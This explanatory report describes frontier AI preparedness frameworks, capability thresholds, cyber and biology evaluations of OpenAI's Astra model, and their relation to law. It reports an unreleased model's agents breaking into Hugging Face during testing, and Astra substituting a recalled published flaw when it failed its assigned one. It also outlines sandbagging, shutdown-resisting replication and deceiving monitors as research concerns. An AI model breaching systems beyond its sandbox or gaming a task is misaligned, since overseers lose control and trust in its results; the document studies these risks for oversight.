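# How AI developers review frontier models before release, and how that review relates to government oversight

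## What a preparedness framework is

A preparedness framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, what protections it requires before it releases a model that has them, and who in the company decides. The term comes from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, but in lower case it refers to any policy of this kind. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework.

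These policies apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single frontier model can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a step in a chemical synthesis. These abilities emerge from training on large amounts of text and other data rather than being programmed individually, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. Laws generally define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, but OpenAI's framework does not depend on any such figure.

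Developers test models before release because the same abilities are often both useful and dangerous. A model that helps a biologist work out why an experiment failed could also help a person with modest training make a known pathogen, and a model that finds security holes for a software company could also find them for a thief. After release, the developer can still monitor how people use the model and close accounts, but not if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

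OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had so far not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, but that it expected this to change soon. Once it does, safety will depend on safeguards rather than on the models' limited capabilities. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, restricting who gets access, or protecting the weights from theft.

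### The review as a series of questions

OpenAI first checks whether a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already dealt with in an earlier review. If so, the framework covers the model. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which further protections become mandatory. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. Roughly, a High model makes known routes to severe harm considerably easier, while a Critical one opens a route with no precedent. "Severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) can be covered even if only OpenAI's own staff use it, which developers call internal deployment.

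To find out what the model can do, staff run automated tests that stand in for dangerous tasks, and they try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

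For a model over a threshold, SAG must then judge whether the safeguards are enough. It uses a second document, the Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work. Staff also assess the residual risk, or the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. SAG may recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of release.

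It only makes recommendations, though. Approval comes from "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI then publishes its main results and reasons, typically in a document called a system card.

The Preparedness Framework contains little about what happens when something goes wrong. In it, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, and to investigate reported breaches of the policy. The fuller procedure is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company wrote to meet legal requirements. Under the incident plan outlined there, staff detect a problem, grade its severity, look for the root cause, fix it, and determine whether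 the law requires the company to tell the authorities.

Some of the danger comes before release, although the review as described above seems to build up to that moment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased model OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly sorts the company's defences by stage, from research through internal deployment to external deployment.

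A public body that wants to use the finished model must decide whether it may use the model for a particular purpose, on whom, and to whom it will be answerable. Suppose a welfare agency wants a model to pick out benefit claims for fraud investigation. The developer's review can give good grounds for thinking that the model will not help anyone build a weapon, but it cannot show that the agency has legal authority to sort claimants this way, or that a person whose payments stop by mistake will learn why and be able to appeal. Such mistakes would also not count as severe harm. If ten thousand families lost a month's income, it would be a public scandal, but the loss would be far below the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI fairly points out that its wider safety work deals with many harms below that threshold, but no developer can give an agency a legal power that it lacks.

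### From a proposal to a legal requirement

The idea dates from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed what it called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer would say in advance how capable a model it could handle safely with its existing protections, and would not exceed that level until it had better ones. Anthropic adopted both the idea and the name. OpenAI credits METR's proposal in its Frontier Governance Framework but chose a different name. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, describes how the company would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models.

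Governments took up the idea the next year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers voluntarily promised to publish frameworks of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so and assesses their frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In February 2025, days before a follow-up summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described how it was keeping its promises and named the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as the body it had set up to bring structure to its decisions.

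OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It dropped two lower risk levels, "low" and "medium", because they had played no part in how the company ran its reviews. It also introduced the Safeguards Report, noting the parallel with Anthropic's revised policy, and based its criteria for choosing which abilities to track partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI had previously checked safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

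In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, OpenAI removed the risk of AI persuasion from the framework on the grounds that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead address this risk through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and through investigations of misuse.

Frameworks also began to gain legal force in 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish one. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which calls for a safety and security framework with a public summary. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy these rules, rather than amending its Preparedness Framework. It published the new document on 28 May 2026 and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the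 foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI now has two frameworks, and they differ. The legal one covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's own framework. The legal framework also covers manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will do more good than testing before it. OpenAI says its own framework sometimes goes further than the law requires, but the law goes further on the damage threshold and on manipulation.

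### A policy that the company can change

The Preparedness Framework is laid out like a regulation, with definitions, thresholds and required steps, but legally it is closer to an internal company policy. OpenAI wrote it and interprets it, with SAG deciding whether a model is covered when that is unclear. The chief executive or a delegate appoints SAG's members and chair, makes the final decision on every release, and may decide without SAG's participation. As with releases, SAG reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. The board and its committee oversee this process, but they are also part of OpenAI.

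The framework does put some pressure on OpenAI, because anyone can compare a release with what the company committed to. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of SAG's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. The commitment to outside testing is weaker, since it applies only where OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. The company also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and it would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met those conditions.

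There is a decent case for this flexibility, because the science of testing is young. The 2023 method of checking safeguards lasted about sixteen months before OpenAI, which invented it, rejected it. A statute requiring that method might still be in force. The drawback is that the most important words are open to interpretation. OpenAI's central promise is that it will not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no probability or degree of confidence for that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the safety practices of AI companies, called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but complained that, without a stated level of assurance, it "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism seems right about the wording. OpenAI plans to set a pass mark for each safeguard,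 but the marks are not in the framework. An outsider with access to the files could check whether staff wrote the reports and whether SAG read them, but would find it much harder to check against the text whether SAG was right to call the remaining risk small enough.

### The version now in force

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework again. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cited two developments from the preceding weeks: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Press accounts differ on how large the revision will be. Constantin writes that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says the company is "looking to evolve"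 it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in a document that largely dates from 2023. The basic design does date from then, but this description understates the 2025 revision, which reorganised the thresholds and added the Safeguards Report.

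OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text is still the current one. In that text, version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model got there. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 framework. This was hardly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise, but it reviewed its most dangerous model so far under a text that it had meant to replace first. Constantin reports that the company also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, a requirement it announced in August without issuing a new framework.

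OpenAI's policy essay of 30 November 2026, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, calls for standards that all leading developers share, so that the more cautious ones do not lose ground. Under these standards, a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. For those thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used together with other tests. Perplexity is a single score for general ability, so using it would be a real departure from version 2, whose thresholds describe particular things that a model could do or help a person do, such as making a known biological weapon. OpenAI has not said whether the next Preparedness Framework will include the idea.

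## Which models are reviewed, and against which thresholds

Developers first decide whether a model needs review. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that its Preparedness Framework covers. The first is any new frontier model that it plans to release. The second is an agent, internal or not, that substantially advances what AI systems can do. The third is a model that has already been reviewed but whose conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer apply, for instance because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or publishes its weights. The fourth is a minor update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

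People can use fine-tuning or open weights to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. This removes a safeguard that the first review relied on, even if the model's abilities haven't changed.

Most small changes to a model do not trigger a review. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures for a model it has distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe the new model is significantly more capable. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, staff choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model) to review. SAG decides doubtful cases.

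### How OpenAI chooses which dangers to track

Staff test a covered model for three kinds of ability, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
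- **Severe:** the harm at the end of the path is large enough to meet OpenAI's definition.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, and with the tools of about 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost, or with that kind of perpetrator.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the event has happened.

Unlike the other criteria, measurability depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. An ability could be extremely dangerous and still go untracked because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI has a second list for such cases, the Research Categories. It promises to study these threats, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible, but not to run those tests before every release.

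There are five Research Categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources while resisting shutdown. Sandbagging is behaving differently in a test than in real use, which makes the test result misleading. The other two categories are nuclear and radiological weapons, and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that watch the model. Before version 2, OpenAI had combined self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication in a single tracked category called Model Autonomy. Of these three, it kept only self-improvement on the tracked list, because it judged its accounts of how the other two would lead to harm too immature.

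### The High and Critical thresholds

The table summarizes the thresholds in the April 2025 text. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A hardened system is one that its owners have protected well. Misalignment means the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, with no malicious user involved.

| Ability | High | What High requires | Critical |
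|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond 2021 tools, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
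| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Finds and builds zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
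| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Security controls | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

If a model reaches Critical in any of the three rows, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

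The requirements at High vary by category. For self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security, with no condition on release, and treats the level mainly as the point by which its larger investments in safety should be well under way. AI Lab Watch pointed out that only the cybersecurity threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment, and was moderately worried about where OpenAI had set the thresholds, especially the cybersecurity one. OpenAI's text is not quite consistent on misalignment, because under long-range autonomy it also lists a misalignment report for any model that is High in any category, though only as a "potential response".

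The second test for Critical self-improvement comes out positive only after faster progress has lasted "several months". In OpenAI's example, a generational step such as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model takes four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, the company would have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the old pace before the test came out positive. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator for that reason and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, for which it gives no comparable number.

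Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied the Critical rule. OpenAI had judged on 7 August 2026 that the model might qualify. By the time of the designation, it had paused some Astra training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back larger training runs for future versions. It restarted the large frontier run on 28 August, four days before announcing the designation. This looks more like a partial slowdown than a halt, but it may still satisfy the rule, because the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI described in September what safeguards for such a model must achieve, but outsiders cannot tell from that description when the company considered the standard settled.

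Critical is OpenAI's highest rating. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave the same rating in November to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, whose predecessor was rated High. OpenAI deployed its first model treated as High for cybersecurity only in February 2026, so within a year the scale had stopped distinguishing OpenAI's most capable models from one another.

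### Why persuasion and nuclear weapons are not tracked

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the removal of persuasion as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argues that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing the origin of AI-made content. A manipulated election does lack an obvious death toll or financial cost. The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion is harder to apply, because influence campaigns work gradually but a stolen election can be very difficult to undo.

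The reasoning on nuclear weapons is almost the reverse. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, and a nuclear explosion would clearly count as severe harm. But the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study how much a model adds to it. Anyone with only a model's advice would also face physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, and tests whether they do.

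OpenAI includes both subjects in its Frontier Governance Framework but, unlike for biology and cybersecurity, defines no levels of ability for either.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk at nearly the same point as OpenAI. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. The companies differ more on AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's number is clearly easier to reach, although the two measures differ slightly, since OpenAI looks at how long a generation of models takes and Anthropic looks at capabilities in general.

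On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it considered the AI self-improvement threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* had reported the prospectus's earlier warning that this might happen soon, and Anthropic's admission that it had not always noticed at once when development accelerated. Yet in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both can be true, because one judgement is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. That seems right, and assessing overall progress is an advantage of Anthropic's approach because it lets a company act before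 any one model fails a test.

Developers also differ in what they commit to do when a model crosses a threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. OpenAI's written policy still requires it to halt at the Critical threshold, however flexibly the company has applied that requirement.

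Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no protective measures. The September 2025 version of its framework includes levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI research, and one for harmful manipulation. A model that could systematically change people's beliefs in high-stakes settings could therefore cross a Google DeepMind threshold without approaching any of OpenAI's.

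A rating from one company does not translate into a rating from another, even when both use the same terms. OpenAI uses "Critical" for the upper of its two levels, while Google DeepMind uses it in the name of every threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across developers, such as timetables for testing and conditions for halting development, but METR cautions that each policy reflects a distinct approach to managing risk.

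### Two definitions of harm, in numbers

OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives no exact figures, but "thousands" of people means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses 50 deaths or $1 billion, so the severe harm threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money.

| Hypothetical harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Severe harm |
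|---|---|---|
| A released pathogen kills 5,000 people | Yes | Yes |
| An attack on hospital computers leads to 300 deaths | Yes | No |
| A computer worm stops ports and factories, at a cost of $20 billion | Yes | No |
| A benefits agency wrongly withholds $1,500 a month from 20,000 households for six months | No ($180 million) | No |
| Police arrest an innocent person after a false facial match | No | No |

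OpenAI's legal framework sorts biological, chemical and cyber abilities into three tiers, and it describes the upper two almost the same way the Preparedness Framework describes High and Critical. OpenAI accepted a definition of harm with much lower figures, but it did not lower how capable a model must be to enter those tiers. This is defensible, because a model that can automate a $200 billion attack can presumably automate a $20 billion one, and the same safeguards should work against both. But a less capable model might be enough for the hospital attack, and neither framework has a separate threshold for it.

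The benefits agency's error would have to reach about 111,000 households for the loss to pass $1 billion. Even then, neither framework has a threshold that concerns sorting benefit claims. A model far behind the frontier can be used for that task and do it badly.

### Where scoping fails

The scope rules also contain vague terms that competent reviewers could disagree about. The test for coverage refers to a "plausible chance", and the thresholds refer to "meaningful" help and "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI has reduced this ambiguity in two ways. It compares models with fixed baselines (the tools of 2021 and the researchers of 2024), so a model cannot look harmless just because it is slightly better than the last one. It also reports having treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule that out.

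Incremental updates are harder to deal with. Unexpected capability is supposed to trigger testing, but staff may discover it only by testing the update. Small gains also add up. If a model improves by 8 per cent in each of five updates, the total gain is 47 per cent, even though no single update may surprise anyone. The general rule would still catch the fifth update if staff compare it with the threshold and not just with the fourth. OpenAI's legal framework offers some further protection. At least every six months, the company decides whether to update its report on its most capable models, partly by considering whether abilities have materially changed since the last report.

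The most serious gap in 2026 was work done before any release. The Preparedness Framework is built around deployment and makes checkpoints during development optional. At High capability, it requires safeguards against misalignment only in cybersecurity, and only for "large-scale" internal deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in a research cluster, which arguably was not a deployment at all. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards it was then using for released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the test.

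OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other model use involving tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, the requirement extends to every use with tools. The scope of these rules depends on what a model can do, which is a sounder basis than whether anyone plans to release it. The company plans for the next Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. In November, OpenAI said that it defends against risks during research by containing models in isolated environments, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model internally.

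The frameworks that developers wrote for regulators do little to fill this gap. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. According to thezvi, Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

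## Measuring what a model can do

Once a model is in scope, staff have to determine whether it has reached a threshold, and they can rarely test this directly. OpenAI, for example, would not give a novice a pathogen to measure how much a chatbot helps them. Staff instead test abilities that the dangerous task would require and infer from the results whether the model has reached the threshold, which is the step where most errors in a capability assessment can arise.

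### From a threat to a score

The work starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm, by what steps, and which steps are hard enough to stop them. SAG reviews and approves it. In biology, OpenAI thinks the obstacles for an expert trying to make something new include having the idea and designing the organism. Its working hypothesis for novices is that they get stuck in the laboratory, because they cannot work out why an experiment failed and lack the hands-on knowledge that experienced people seldom write down. If novices fail for another reason, such as being unable to get the materials, a model could do very well on every laboratory test without adding much danger.

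Staff then pick proxy tests for those obstacles and give each one an indicative threshold, a score that would suggest the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI commits to setting these thresholds in advance. That matters because a company that sees the result first can usually find a reason to raise the threshold slightly. The table shows the four tests for High biological capability in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

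| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 experts) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 108 | 54% (80th percentile of 19 experts) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
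| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds are less exact than they look, because the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on how two or three of them performed that day.

The last column is there because OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation, meaning tests that approximate the most an attacker could get out of the model. Staff are supposed to use the highest settings, the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it keep working on a task), and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If the company plans to publish the weights, they should also try fine-tuning, because attackers will. For these four tests, OpenAI used a version that did refuse, so it counted each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate.

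On the test of unwritten knowledge, this adjustment changes the result. Astra's two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. It got 86 per cent of the questions it answered right, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the refused ones right. So OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is above the threshold seems correct, even though its unadjusted score is well below it.

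The automated tests use few enough resources to run on every covered model. If they leave doubt, SAG can order slower studies, which OpenAI calls deep dives. Staff put the scores into the Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how SAG interprets them, such as a suspicion that test questions had leaked. SAG is meant to judge all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so crossing or missing an indicative threshold does not decide the outcome by itself. Astra missed one of the four biology thresholds, and two of the three tests it passed may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI still treated Astra as High as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

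For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests and introduced three new ones based on unpublished experimental data. It set preliminary thresholds, which it expects to revise, after internal discussion and, for the new tests, a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests. It came closest on a test of predicting how variants of a virus used in gene therapy would behave, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its predecessor scored 0.529.

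### Why a score is a lower bound

A single verified success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different tools, more time or different instructions. OpenAI therefore treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Testers can also miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts at a task, ten attempts will all fail about 60 per cent of the time. Even a much lower success rate can matter, because an attacker may be willing to fail 99 times to succeed once. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need around 300 failures in a row, and the result would still apply only to the set-up they had used.

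Ruling out an ability is much harder than showing that it is present, and the gap widens as models improve. When models were plainly incompetent at laboratory troubleshooting, their failures on easy tests were good evidence that they would fail at harder tasks. Once a model passes the easy tests, developers no longer have that evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not exclude meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. None of those companies had shown that its model gave such help.

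### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity assessment of Astra went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in under four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, explains that after expert assessments and internal tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out the Critical level. This provisional judgment let OpenAI begin tightening its controls before it had the evidence to determine whether Astra had crossed the threshold, which is sensible when that evidence takes weeks to gather and the model is already running.

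Astra's score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, is the most striking result from the automated tests but one of the least informative. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running JavaScript code, and the model tries to turn each into a working attack. Graders check 16 stages of progress, and a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends in complete control of the program. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

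OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because Astra's training data could have included these flaws, a problem called contamination. In one task, Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the program. The Critical threshold concerns unpublished flaws, so a test that a model can pass by recalling published ones does not measure whether the model has reached that threshold.

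OpenAI responded with a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found two previously unreported flaws outside the set and used them in its attacks. OpenAI is reporting both to the software's maintainers.

### What 20 flaws can settle

A set of 20 is small. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true success rates compatible with what testers observed. With n items and an observed rate p, the 95 per cent interval is

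(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The table applies this to some hypothetical results on a set of 20.

| Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

A model that succeeded on 14 flaws might succeed on anywhere from about half to more than four-fifths of a larger set of similar flaws. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either side would take about 320 flaws, and V8's developers probably don't introduce that many serious ones in a summer.

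Small test sets are better at comparing models when the difference between them is large. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 challenges based on software like that used in the company's own systems. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. The confidence intervals for their success rates, 27 to 65 per cent and 1 to 22 per cent, do not overlap, so Astra is almost certainly better at these challenges, although its true success rate is still uncertain.

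The formula also assumes that the items are independent draws from whatever the tester cares about, and they seldom are. All 20 replacement flaws are in one engine, so a perfect score would reveal little about databases or industrial controllers. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, has 262 items drawn from only 19 programs. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the items within four attempts, against 68.7 per cent for its predecessor. The gap is big, but the effective sample size is closer to 19 than to 262.

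The two unreported flaws probably matter more to the Critical finding than the success rate on the other 20. They are direct evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws, however wide the confidence interval on that success rate is.

### The expert assessments

OpenAI's specialists then told Astra to break into two real, well-protected targets: a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra worked at maximum effort with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer it. Ordinarily a human researcher would stop an agent from wasting a day on a dead end, so this was a fairly strict test of what Astra could do alone.

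Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on the browser. The specialists then noticed that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it found several unknown flaws and went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded from these attacks and the automated results that Astra meets the threshold.

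Irregular, an outside company, got slightly different results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, which tests attacks on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in a widely deployed database system and in an up-to-date mobile device. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest tier, "Elite".

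The Elite result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because zero out of seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35 per cent. Irregular also sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, which did not predict the results very well. Astra solved 30 per cent of the Medium challenges and 39 per cent of the Hard ones, and its predecessor's success rate rose slightly with each step up in expected difficulty.

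Whether these results meet the Critical level depends mostly on the word "many", because one of the two routes to that level requires unaided attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI demonstrated such attacks on two targets in its own laboratory. Irregular's examples add variety, but its browser attack worked with a major protection switched off. Two targets are too few to count as "many", so the public evidence does not prove that Astra meets the criterion as written. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical still looks right. To decide otherwise, the company would have had to believe that its specialists happened to choose the only two systems on which Astra could succeed. Being wrong about that would have been far more dangerous than applying strict controls to a model that did not quite need them.

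### A trial with people in a laboratory

The biology tests measure how well a model answers questions, but the threat model is about what a person could do with the answers. The most direct way to measure that is to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare their laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind, in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of real laboratory tasks.

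The main outcome was finishing the whole core sequence. In groups of roughly equal size, four people with AI assistance (5.2 per cent) finished, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the comparison is very weak evidence of whether AI assistance helped. A rough interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.22 to 2.8, so the result is consistent with AI assistance cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

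The researchers got more information from the data by pooling results from the individual tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated an uplift of 1.4 times for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but no benefit and a benefit large enough to worry about are both well within the interval.

The trial is evidence that the mid-2025 models its participants used could not turn novices into competent virologists, since it would probably have detected a fivefold improvement on a typical task. It is also a reason to be cautious about written tests, because good answers to troubleshooting questions may be of little use to someone who cannot tell which question to ask.

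The trial cannot show that Astra is safe, because Astra came out more than a year after the models tested. The newer model may explain procedures better, or ask for a photograph of the failed experiment and notice what the novice missed. People may also have become better at using AI since then, which is a form of elicitation that no developer controls. Trials like this take months, while developers replace their models several times a year, so the results will nearly always describe an older model. They are probably most useful for comparing the models' scores on written tests with what people achieved using them, which would help developers interpret the next model's scores.

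### How tests mislead

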